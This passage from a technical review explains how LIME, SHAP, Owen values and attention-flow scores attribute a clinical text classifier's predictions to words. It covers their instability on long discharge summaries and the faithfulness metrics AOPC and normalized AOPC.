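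Mardaoui and Garreau also proved that LIME gives sensible scores for simple models. If a model only checks whether one particular word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and all others 0, provided it draws enough copies. If two models are added together, their scores for each word add up too. Both results leave out the step where LIME selects $K$ words. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width, although the choice can change the scores.

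### The Shapley value

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on a method from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed the method in 1953 to divide a jointly earned payoff among players who contribute different amounts. For a text classifier, the players are words, and a group's payoff is the classifier's output when only those words are present.

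One way to divide the payoff is to add the words one at a time and credit each with the change it causes. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. The note has six:

| Order of adding the words | no | chest | pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, chest, pain | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| no, pain, chest | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| chest, no, pain | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| chest, pain, no | −0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
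| pain, no, chest | −0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| pain, chest, no | −0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.283** | **0.167** | **0.217** |

Adding "no" first doesn't change the probability, because there is nothing yet to negate, but adding it last lowers the probability by 0.70. Every row sums to 0.10, the difference between the probabilities for the full note (0.20) and the empty one (0.10), so the averages also sum to 0.10.

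The general formula groups together the orders in which the same words $S$ come before word $i$. If $F$ is the set of all words and $v(S)$ the output when only the words in $S$ are present, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

In a three-word note, the fraction is 1/3 when $S$ is empty or contains both other words, and 1/6 when $S$ contains one of them. The effect of deleting a word from the full note therefore has a weight of 1/3 in that word's Shapley value. In a document of $n$ tokens, the weight is only $1/n$.

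An additive explanation gives each word a score and adds the scores up. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given way of removing words, Shapley values are the only such scores that satisfy three conditions. Local accuracy requires the scores plus the output for the empty text to equal the output for the full text. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to score zero. Consistency requires that a word's score not fall if the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other words.

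Game theorists usually describe the Shapley value by a different set of conditions, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use. A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, two players with identical effects get the same share, and the shares from two games add up when the games are combined. The first condition is probably the most useful for checking a classifier. If the hospital's letterhead never changes the classifier's output, whichever other words are present, its exact Shapley value is zero.

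The proof does not specify how to remove a word. Lundberg and Lee define the output without a word as the model's average output over the words that could have been in its place, given the remaining words. This average is hard to compute for text, so software usually replaces the word with a mask token or deletes it. These methods can give different values of $v(S)$ and therefore different Shapley values, all of which satisfy the conditions.

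Users of SHAP also choose which model output to explain. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP to a classifier that labels medical studies as methodologically rigorous or not, and explained its logits instead of its probabilities. The logit of a probability $p$ is the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so the same change in $p$ changes the logit more when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. In the note "no chest pain", the Shapley values on the logit scale are −1.45 for "no", 1.02 for "chest" and 1.24 for "pain". They sum to 0.81, which is the logit for the full note minus the logit for the empty note.

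The starting point also affects what the scores mean. Zhou and colleagues' classifier gives an input of only padding an 11.7% probability of being rigorous. Scores calculated from such a starting point measure how the words moved the probability from 11.7%, not from 50%.

### KernelSHAP

An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of words. That is eight runs for three words, over a million for twenty, and about $10^{154}$ for 512 tokens. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead estimates all the Shapley values at once with a weighted linear regression, as LIME does. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) accordingly describes KernelSHAP as a linear approximation of the classifier on perturbed inputs. For a text of $M$ words, a copy with $|z'|$ words left gets the weight

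$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

The binomial coefficient in the denominator is the number of different copies with that many words left. Copies of intermediate length are the most numerous, so each gets a small weight. In a 15-word text, a copy with one word left weighs 1,716 times as much as a copy with seven left. A copy with one word missing weighs the same as a copy with one word left, whereas LIME's default kernel gives the copy with one word missing about 80 times the weight of the copy with one word left.

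The formula divides by zero for the empty text and the complete text, so their weights are infinite. The linear model must therefore match the classifier exactly on both texts. KernelSHAP also drops LIME's limit of $K$ words, because leaving words out of the linear model would generally change the result.

In the three-word note, KernelSHAP gives all six partial versions the same weight of 1/3. It therefore differs from the equally weighted linear fit only in having to match the classifier's outputs for the empty and full notes. Without this requirement, the fit predicts 0.20 for the empty note and 0.40 for the full one, while the classifier's actual outputs are 0.10 and 0.20. The requirement lowers each word's score by 0.033, from −0.25, 0.20 and 0.25 to the Shapley values −0.283, 0.167 and 0.217.

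LIME's scores are generally not Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee describe its weights as heuristic choices and show that the resulting scores can violate local accuracy, consistency or both. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, but with a long document it can run only a small sample of the word combinations. Lundberg and Lee's proof that Shapley values satisfy both properties applies to the exact values, not to these estimates.

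### Owen values and the partition explainer

For text, many people who use SHAP use a different algorithm, the partition explainer. It builds a tree by joining neighbouring tokens into phrases and phrases into longer chunks. It then divides the credit, first between the largest chunks and then within each of them. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* explains that game theorists call the results Owen values, or Winter values when groups are nested inside groups.

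An Owen value also averages over orders, but only those that keep each group together. If "chest" and "pain" form a group, "no" can come before or after them but not between them. This leaves four of the six orders, and averaging over them gives "no" −0.35, "chest" 0.20 and "pain" 0.25. If the tree instead joins "no" and "chest", the scores are −0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. Both sets sum to 0.10, so checking the total would not identify which tree the software used.

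Grouping saves a lot of computation. Each further split doubles both the number of groups and the number of contexts the algorithm has to try, because the neighbouring group can be present or absent. With a balanced tree, the number of classifier runs therefore grows with the square of the number of tokens, reaching on the order of 262,000 for 512 tokens. Zhou and colleagues chose the partition explainer because exact Shapley values are impractical for inputs of this length.

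Even this is too many runs for routine use, so users set a limit. When the algorithm reaches it, the remaining credit stays with whole chunks instead of being divided among their tokens. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook, this is acceptable for text, where it makes sense to credit a continuous passage. If the algorithm stopped before splitting "chest pain", the explanation would be −0.35 for "no" and 0.45 for "chest pain". A coder might well prefer this, since neither "chest" nor "pain" alone identifies the complaint.

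According to the SHAP documentation, a group's total credit does not depend on how the classifier behaves when perturbation breaks the group apart. For example, the probability of 0.30 for a note containing only "chest" affects how "chest" and "pain" divide their total credit of 0.45, but not the total itself. This helps if the classifier never saw such fragments in training, but only when the tree groups the right words together.

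### Why the scores differ

All the scores for "no chest pain" come from the same eight probabilities.

| Method | no | chest | pain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one word from the full note | −0.70 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 |
| Adding one word to the empty note | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Linear fit, all eight versions weighted equally | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| LIME's sampling, very wide kernel | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
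| LIME's sampling, default kernel | −0.23 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value | −0.283 | 0.167 | 0.217 | 0.10 |
| Owen value, "chest pain" grouped | −0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The methods disagree because the words interact. If each word always changed the probability by the same amount regardless of the others, every method in the table would give the same scores. Here the effect of "no" ranges from 0 to −0.70, depending on the other words. Deletion measures only the effect in the full note, while the other methods average over different versions of the note or weight them differently.

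A single score for "no" cannot show that the word matters only when it has something to negate. Adding the Shapley values of "chest" and "pain" to the starting value of 0.10 gives 0.48, but the classifier outputs 0.90 for "chest pain". Deletion is more useful for explaining why this note received a low probability, because it shows that removing "no" would change the answer. It is misleading about whether the classifier recognises chest pain at all. The Shapley values are a better guide to that, and running the classifier on "chest pain" is better still.

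An attention map of the same note might give the three words weights of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. These weights have no sign, so a reader could take all three words as evidence for a cardiac complaint, even though "no" lowers the probability.

Attention weights always sum to one, so their total is also uninformative. The Shapley values sum to 0.10 for "no chest pain" and 0.80 for "chest pain", which is how far the words in each phrase moved the probability.

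### Can attention scores be Shapley values?

If attention scores were Shapley values of some useful game, they would have the same guarantees and require much less computation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky set out to prove which attention scores are Shapley values.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky first prove that attention weights cannot be Shapley values if some positions receive more attention than others. Shapley values divide the whole payoff, so the payoff has to be the total attention. A position that attends to others gives out weights that sum to 1, so it adds 1 to the payoff of every group it joins, and its Shapley value has to be 1. An input token gives out no attention, and when it is absent the others receive its share, so it adds nothing and its Shapley value has to be 0. Real attention weights don't match these values, because some input tokens receive attention and some positions receive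 more than others. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky extend the argument to attention rollout.

The result depends on this definition of the payoff. Any list of numbers is a set of Shapley values for some payoff, because one can define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' numbers. Shapley values are therefore useful only if the payoff is a quantity that people want to divide.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reach the opposite conclusion for attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes. In their game, the players are all from one layer, such as the input tokens, and a group's payoff is the total flow when only its members can carry flow. Each player's Shapley value is then its outflow. They assume in their proof that blocking one player doesn't change the flow through the others.

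Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that this assumption is false because players in the same layer can compete for capacity later in the network. The two-token model with attention-flow scores of 0.70 and 0.60 shows this. Each score is the most that one token can send on its own, but the output position can receive only 1.00 in total. If the group's payoff is the maximum flow its members can send, the first token contributes 0.70 when it joins first and 0.40 when it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.55, and the second token's is 0.45.

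Metzger and colleagues avoid the competition by calculating a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its tokens' flows. The scores of 0.70 and 0.60 are then Shapley values, but they divide a payoff of 1.30, which is more than the network can carry. They call the correspondence between the flows and Shapley values trivial.

Calculating the flow only once, for all tokens together, creates a different problem. In the same model, several flows reach the maximum of 1.00, and the first token's share can be anything from 0.40 to 0.70, so which token looks more important depends on the solution the algorithm happens to find. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, report that such ties are common in practice and that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky overlooked them. They add a penalty that keeps the flow away from the capacity limits, which leaves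 only one solution, and prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. Their method can also use gradients, or attention weights multiplied by gradients, as the capacities.

This repair makes the scores unique, but they still divide up flow through a graph rather than the probability of the label. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. Flow is also never negative, so it could not give "no" the score of −0.283 that SHAP does, even though both sets of scores can be called Shapley values.

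### Attention, gradients and LIME in a one-layer model

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* compares the methods by deriving their scores from the parameters of its one-layer transformer. With one head, the model's raw score is again the weighted sum $f = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t$, where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$ and $s_t$ is that token's own score.

The gradient with respect to the token's input vector $e_t$ is

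$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\,\big[\,u + (s_t - f)\,r\,\big]$$

Changing the token's vector affects the output in two ways. It changes the content the token contributes, in the direction $u$, which depends on the value and output matrices. It also changes how much attention the token receives, in the direction $r$, which depends on the key matrix and the query. Extra attention raises the output only if the token's score $s_t$ is above the current output $f$.

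The factor $\alpha_t$ multiplies the whole expression, so a token with very little attention tends to have a small gradient. This partly explains why attention and gradients often agree. If we hold the attention weights fixed, as in Jain and Wallace's comparison, only $u$ remains in the brackets, so the length of the gradient is exactly proportional to the attention weight in this one-head model.

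For a long text without repeated words and a wide kernel, LIME's score for the word at position $t$ is approximately proportional to

$$\alpha_t s_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, s_{h,t}$$

where $h$ stands for the placeholder that replaces a removed word. The first product is what the word contributes to the output, and the second is what the placeholder would contribute in its place.

LIME's scores depend on the choice of placeholder for removed words. Suppose a longer note contains "no", "chest" and "pain", with attention weights of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03 and scores of −2, 1 and 2. If the placeholder contributes nothing, LIME's scores are proportional to −0.10, 0.02 and 0.06. If the placeholder had the same weight and score as "no", LIME would give "no" a score of zero.

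*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* also shows the difference on a real review. All the methods marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and a signed version of Input×Gradient showed any words as negative. Only the attention maps ranked "popular" highest.

LIME's formula gives each word one number and adds the numbers up. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that an additive model like this generally cannot describe a one-layer transformer exactly. In an additive model, a second "pain" would add to the score just as the first did. But a one-layer transformer without position information gives "pain" and "pain pain" the same output, because attention takes a weighted average, and the average of two identical vectors is the same vector. Leemann and colleagues therefore propose giving each word two scores,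 one for its own effect and one for its weight in combination with other words.

Their argument compares texts of different lengths, so it applies most directly when software deletes words. The LIME formula assumes that a placeholder replaces each removed word, which keeps the length the same, and that the text is so long that one word hardly changes the other attention weights. The two results are therefore compatible.

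The model behind these formulas lacks the residual connections, feed-forward networks and additional layers of a clinical encoder. Its value vectors depend only on a token and its position, so "no" contributes the same score at a given position whether the next words are "chest pain" or "change". A deeper model can combine "no" with the words it negates before the last layer computes its attention weights. LIME and SHAP run the whole classifier, so they can still measure the effect of this combination on the output, but the formulas no longer relate LIME and SHAP scores to any one layer's attention weights. Approximation errors in the formulas may also grow from layer to layer.

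## Where LIME and SHAP fail on clinical text

Two runs of LIME or SHAP on the same note and classifier can highlight different words. Critics raised the same objection to attention, that one prediction can come with several different attention maps. LIME and SHAP also calculate their scores from masked notes that no hospital would ever give its classifier. This problem resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that a trained model might never produce the attention weights that Jain and Wallace searched for.

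### Notes unlike any in the training data

LIME generates copies of a note that are missing about half its words on average. Pretraining exposes an encoder to mask tokens, but developers fine-tune it on complete notes, so it never learns which codes to assign to a note with many missing words. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, which the training data never taught the model to classify, so its output depends largely on training settings and chance. If the model gives "pleasant" a 0.6 probability of being positive and the mask token 0.2, the word's score is the difference, 0.4. A second model, trained from a different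 random seed, might also give "pleasant" 0.6 but give the mask token 0.7, and the same word would score −0.1.

These scores correctly measure how much masking the word changes this model's output, and Hase and colleagues do not dispute that. They object that people expect a score to show what the model learned from its data, when it partly reflects the random seed.

The way software removes a word also matters. LIME usually deletes words from text, which can create new phrases. For example, deleting "fever" from "no fever, pneumonia confirmed" leaves "no, pneumonia confirmed". Replacing the word with a mask token keeps the gap visible. Padding tokens normally fill unused positions after the end of a text, so they are out of place in the middle of a sentence. Even a text made only of padding is not neutral. Zhou and colleagues' classifier gave such a text a score of 11.7% for rigour, far below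 the 41.5% of studies in their sample that were rigorous. They warn that this low starting point may inflate the scores of words associated with rigour. They used it for integrated gradients, but SHAP also measures from a starting point.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each method and measured how far accuracy fell, so any difference came from the method. Accuracy fell least when they used mask tokens or blocked all attention to the removed positions. On film-review sentences, replacing token vectors with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than using mask tokens, and deleting tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention. Averaging over plausible replacement words, which is closest to Lundberg and Lee's definition of a missing word, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

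Training on masked text largely removed these differences. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example that kept only 5% to 50% of its tokens, along with the original label. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on complete text fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. In medical coding, however, the original label can be wrong for the masked text. If the mask hides the only mention of hypertension, the model learns to assign the code I10 without evidence.

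Edin and colleagues used a form of masked training that partly avoids this problem. They searched for masks that hid about 90% of the input but hardly changed the predicted codes, then trained the model to give the same output with and without the mask. They did this to make the model rely less on irrelevant tokens, but it also means the model has been trained on masked notes.

Both repairs require access to the model. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) instead correct the outputs of a finished classifier. They found that masking irrelevant parts of a brain scan pushed a tumour classifier towards "healthy" even when the tumour was still visible. They replace the raw scores $z$ with $Wz + b$, fitting $W$ and $b$ so that predictions on masked inputs match those on complete ones. They tested this correction on scans and medical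 exam questions, but show better LIME and SHAP explanations only for the scans.

This correction would be hard to transfer to medical coding. With 8,921 codes, $W$ and $b$ contain about 80 million numbers, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes. They suggest a smaller version that rescales each class separately. But if SHAP explains the raw score of one code, rescaling that score multiplies every word's SHAP value by the same factor, so the ranking of the words doesn't change. Sridhar and colleagues also propose a separate correction for each masking rate, which could change the ranking.

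Because LIME and SHAP rely on unusual inputs, someone can also deliberately build a biased model that looks harmless under both methods. Slack and colleagues showed this in 2020, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) recounts.

### Repeated runs that disagree

LIME and KernelSHAP estimate their scores from a random sample of masked copies of the text, so a new sample gives different scores. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran KernelSHAP five times on a fine-tuned BERT's predictions for each of 500 restaurant and business reviews. They compared the runs by Spearman's rank correlation and by how many of the top five tokens two runs shared.

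| Masked copies per review | Rank correlation between runs | Shared tokens in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 |

With 200 copies, a common setting, two runs typically agreed on only one of their five most important tokens. Stability was much worse at 20 tokens than for shorter texts and kept falling as texts got longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that a few short phrases often decide the label. A longer text contains more phrases, so a random sample is more likely to miss the combinations that matter. Their longest texts were far shorter than a discharge summary, which would probably need many more copies for the same stability.

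LIME seems steadier, though the tests differ. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) varied the number of copies between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared the explanations with those from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 84% for patients' descriptions of symptoms, which average 29 tokens, and 71.5% for film reviews, which average 230. Below about 4,000 copies, even a slight change in the number altered the film-review explanations considerably.

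Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. The number that guarantees a given precision grows at least with the ninth power of the number of distinct words $d$, and it also depends on the kernel width $\nu$:

$$n \gtrsim d^{9}\, e^{10/\nu^2}$$

This leaves out the terms for the desired precision and certainty. Doubling the vocabulary of a note multiplies the bound by 512. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential alone is about $10^{69}$, so the formula is useless for choosing a sample size. LIME does far better in practice. For reviews of about 30 distinct words, 100 runs with 5,000 copies agreed well with the theoretical scores. But the proof doesn't guarantee similar agreement for a summary with a thousand distinct words.

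A narrower kernel makes sampling less efficient. At a width of 0.1, a copy missing half its words has a weight of 0.014, compared with 0.50 at the default width, which means far fewer copies influence the result. The width also changes the values the scores settle on, so drawing more copies cannot resolve disagreements between widths. Mardaoui and Garreau found that in one review, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and for it above 0.2.

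The choice of model can change an explanation more than sampling noise does. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a KernelSHAP variance of 0.007 between runs on one model and 0.145 between different models. Those models used tabular data, which usually has far fewer features than a discharge summary has tokens.

Fixing the random seed makes LIME repeatable but only hides the variation. *Green LIME* (2025) proposes using statistical design of experiments to choose the copies instead of drawing them at random. A user could also run the explanation several times and highlight only the words that stay near the top. LIME's own measure of fit cannot replace this check, since *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found, again on tabular data, that the measure stayed almost constant while the scores changed.

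Yang and colleagues trained a second BERT to predict Shapley values directly from the text. It learned from scores estimated with 25 random orders per text, a slower method whose repeated runs correlated at 0.84. The new model gives the same scores every time and takes less than 50 milliseconds. However, developers have to train a new one for each classifier, with thousands of examples that take a lot of computation to produce, and its scores can be wrong even though they don't vary.

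### Repeated diagnoses, negations and set phrases

Suppose a summary mentions pneumonia five times, and any one mention is enough to raise the code's probability from 0.05 to 0.95. Deleting one mention leaves the probability at 0.95. But if the classifier needs all three words of a phrase such as "congestive heart failure" for the same increase, deleting any one of them returns the probability to 0.05.

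| Method | Each of five sufficient mentions | Each word of a three-word phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one from the full note | 0 | 0.90 |
| Adding one to the empty note | 0.90 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.18 | 0.30 |

*TracLLM* (2025), which presents a method for finding the passages behind a language model's answer, proves that a relevant passage has a positive Shapley value both when any one relevant passage is enough to produce the answer and when all of them are necessary. But Shapley values still split the credit among repeated mentions of the same finding. If five mentions of pneumonia share a total of 0.90 equally, each scores 0.18 and ranks below a word that occurs once and scores 0.20. A developer could easily mistake that word for the classifier's main evidence.

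Repetition also makes sampled scores noisier. In any order of adding words, the mention of pneumonia added first gets all 0.90 and the other four get nothing. With 25 random orders, each mention's score has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so some mentions will look two or three times as important as others by chance.

If a note mentions "pneumonia" five times, LIME by default gives all five mentions a single score. Grouping them doesn't help if the doctor also wrote "PNA" or "lung infection", because the classifier can use any of these expressions when the others are removed. The single score also combines mentions with different meanings, such as "pneumonia ruled out on admission" and "developed pneumonia on day five", so the highlighting cannot show which one the classifier used.

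If LIME scores each occurrence of a word separately, its sampling hides much of the repeated evidence. When a long note mentions the same evidence five times, each mention can make a difference only in the perturbed copies that lack the other four, which are about one in five. Those copies are missing about five sixths of the note's words on average, and LIME's default kernel gives a copy that short a weight of about 0.06.

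Negation has wider scope in clinical notes than in most prose. In "denies fever, cough or chest pain", "denies" negates three symptoms, so masking it produces a note that asserts all three. The change in a code's probability is the combined effect of three changed statements. By default, LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once, so removing "no" reverses still more findings.

Masking words in groups helps with phrases and negations. If the software masks "no evidence of pneumonia" as one unit, it never runs the classifier on a version of the note where that phrase has become "evidence of pneumonia". Repeated mentions of a diagnosis need a different kind of grouping, because they are scattered through the document. Software could mask all the expressions for one diagnosis together, but it would first need a reliable way to find them and to keep negated mentions separate.

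### The cost of a long summary

Suppose a classifier takes a 6,000-token discharge summary and returns probabilities for 300 candidate codes. According to *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), the number of model runs needed to estimate Shapley values from random orders is the number of orders times the number of units. The paper uses 50 orders for about ten passages, or about 500 runs. If each token of the discharge summary is a unit, even 25 orders require 150,000 runs. The table compares this with other methods, and with treating the summary as 300 sentences of 20 tokens each.

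| Method | Runs for 6,000 tokens | Runs for 300 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Masking one unit at a time | 6,001 | 301 |
| LIME with its default sample | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Shapley values from 25 random orders | 150,000 | 7,500 |
| Partition explainer, divided down to single units | 36 million | 90,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | about $10^{1806}$ | about $10^{90}$ |

At 20 classifier runs per second, LIME would take about four minutes. SHAP would take two hours with the 25 random orders and three weeks with the complete partition. LIME is this fast only because its default sample does not grow with the document. If LIME scores all 6,000 tokens separately, the sample contains fewer altered copies of the document than there are scores to estimate, so it could not determine the scores even without noise.

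Explaining all 300 codes need not take more runs than explaining one, because each run returns the probabilities for every code and the software can reuse them. If the software draws new perturbed copies of the text for each code, LIME needs 1.5 million runs, which take about 21 hours.

If a model encodes 128-token segments separately, as PLM-ICD does, masking one token affects only one of the summary's 47 segments, and the software can reuse the vectors of the other 46. LIME and SHAP gain little from this shortcut because they mask words throughout the document.

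Removing whole sentences instead of individual words reduces the time for 25 random orders from two hours to about six minutes. It also keeps phrases and negations intact, and a note with a missing sentence looks more like a real note than one with thousands of gaps. But a highlighted sentence doesn't show whether the classifier relied on "pneumonia" or on the name of the ward next to it, and it is about ten times as long as the average evidence span. Sentence-level explanations may be good enough for a coder looking for the right passage, but not for someone checking whether the classifier relies on shortcuts.

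A compromise is to score the sentences first and then the words in the five highest-scoring sentences. With 25 orders at each stage, this takes about 10,000 runs. It fails if the important sentences repeat one another, because each may then score too low to reach the second stage.

The partition explainer also reduces the number of model runs by splitting only some of its chunks. Zhou and colleagues report that it used 86 runs for a 512-token text, far too few to split the text into single tokens. If spread evenly, those runs would divide the text into little more than eight chunks of 64 tokens each, so many of the scores probably apply to a whole chunk rather than a single token.

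### Small edits that move the highlights

If a doctor words a note slightly differently and the predicted codes stay the same, a useful explanation should not change much. *DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) tested this on three kinds of medical text, using edits chosen to disturb the explanation without changing the predicted labels. It compared explanations before and after the edits by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The methods tested did not include LIME or SHAP. They did include DeepLIFT, which scores words by comparing the network's internal signals with those for a reference input.

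| Text | Plain gradient | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of cancer research | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Patients' drug reviews | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Attention was the most stable method on discharge summaries, but a stable explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. A map that always highlighted the first token would get a perfect stability score of 1. Attention weights are also never negative, so the similarity of two attention maps cannot fall below zero. The edits did not fully preserve meaning either. The edited summaries scored between 0.82 and 0.88 for medical similarity, where 1 is the maximum, so some of the change in the explanations may have been justified.

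Ivankay and colleagues also trained classifiers to keep their explanations stable under such edits. This raised the similarity for integrated gradients from 0.06 to 0.65 on the abstracts and from 0.48 to 0.86 on the drug reviews. They don't report how this training performed on discharge summaries. A simpler method, training on edited texts without regard to the explanations, left the similarity for integrated gradients at 0.00 on the summaries.

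The closest evidence on LIME comes from Burger and colleagues, who tested it on symptom descriptions that three classifiers sorted into 21 diagnoses. In one case, two small edits moved "joint" (in "joint pain") from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking without changing the diagnosis. Across the dataset, 67% to 74% of the top three words stayed in the top three after the edits. When LIME was run again on the unedited text, 76% to 88% stayed, so much of the change would have happened without the edits.

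Burger and colleagues criticise an earlier test for using only 500 copies, which makes LIME look less stable than it is. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) repeats the warning that the test's design may have underestimated LIME's stability. Anyone measuring the effect of an edit therefore first needs to measure how much repeated runs on the original text differ.

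## How faithfulness is measured and how the methods score

A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. Researchers have no ground truth to check explanations against, so they test word scores indirectly, by masking words in order of score and watching the classifier's output. If the top-scored words matter, the predicted probability should fall quickly when they are masked. Most published rankings of attention maps, LIME and SHAP are based on some version of this test.

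### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues named the two standard measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in their 2020 benchmark, *ERASER*. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted probability falls when the tester masks the highest-scored words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the tester masks all but the highest-scored words, so lower is better.

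Suppose a classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.90. If masking the three top-scored words lowers this to 0.20, comprehensiveness is 0.70. If those three words alone still give 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05.

A reasonable explanation can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If a summary mentions pneumonia five times and any one mention is enough for the classifier's prediction, a map that highlights two of them has sufficiency and comprehensiveness both near zero, which is excellent for sufficiency but very poor for comprehensiveness.

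Both numbers also depend on how many words the tester masks. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) deals with this by removing the words one after another and averaging the falls:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus r_{1:i}})\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability for the full text, $r$ is the order of removal, and $x_{\setminus r_{1:i}}$ is the text without the first $i$ words in that order. In the example, suppose the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20 as the top three words are removed. The drops from 0.90 are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.70, and their average, the AOPC, is 0.467. A method that found the same three words but ranked the weakest first might produce probabilities of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.20, for an AOPC of 0.35.

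In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) remove words until none are left. Removing the highest-scored words first gives comprehensiveness, and removing the lowest-scored words first gives sufficiency. Other researchers stop earlier or remove words in steps of 10%, so scores from different studies are rarely on the same scale.

When every word is removed in turn, AOPC does less to distinguish good rankings from poor ones in long documents. Suppose, for example, that a 1,000-word note mentions a diagnosis five times, and that any one mention is enough to keep the predicted probability at 0.90, but removing all five reduces it to zero. A ranking that puts the five mentions first has an AOPC of 0.896. A ranking that puts them in places 46 to 50 still scores 0.856, although a coder who looked at the top ten words would see none of them.

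### Why scores from different models are not comparable

AOPC depends on the classifier as well as on the explanation. Edin and colleagues show this with four toy models, each of which reads four features and outputs 1 when all four are present. They calculated the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removing the features can produce.

| How the model computes its output | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
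|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 for the four features | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Adds 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Adds 0.7 if feature 1 *or* 2 is present, and 0.3 if 3 *or* 4 is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Adds 0.7 if features 1 *and* 2 are present, and 0.3 if 3 *and* 4 are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The correct feature scores for the first two models are the numbers they add. A perfect explanation gets a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on a single feature. In the last two rows, the worst possible explanation of the "and" model scores 0.65, which is higher than the 0.60 for the best possible explanation of the "or" model. A classifier that accepts any of several mentions of a diagnosis behaves like the "or" model, so even good explanations of it will look poor.

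The highest possible AOPC also differs between trained networks. On short restaurant and business reviews, it was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but low for the BERT model.

The remedy is to rescale each score between its limits:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

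If the lowest possible score in the pneumonia example is 0.10 and the highest is 0.60, the AOPC of 0.467 becomes 0.367/0.50, or 0.733. The explanation's score is about three quarters of the way from the score for the worst order of removal to the score for the best.

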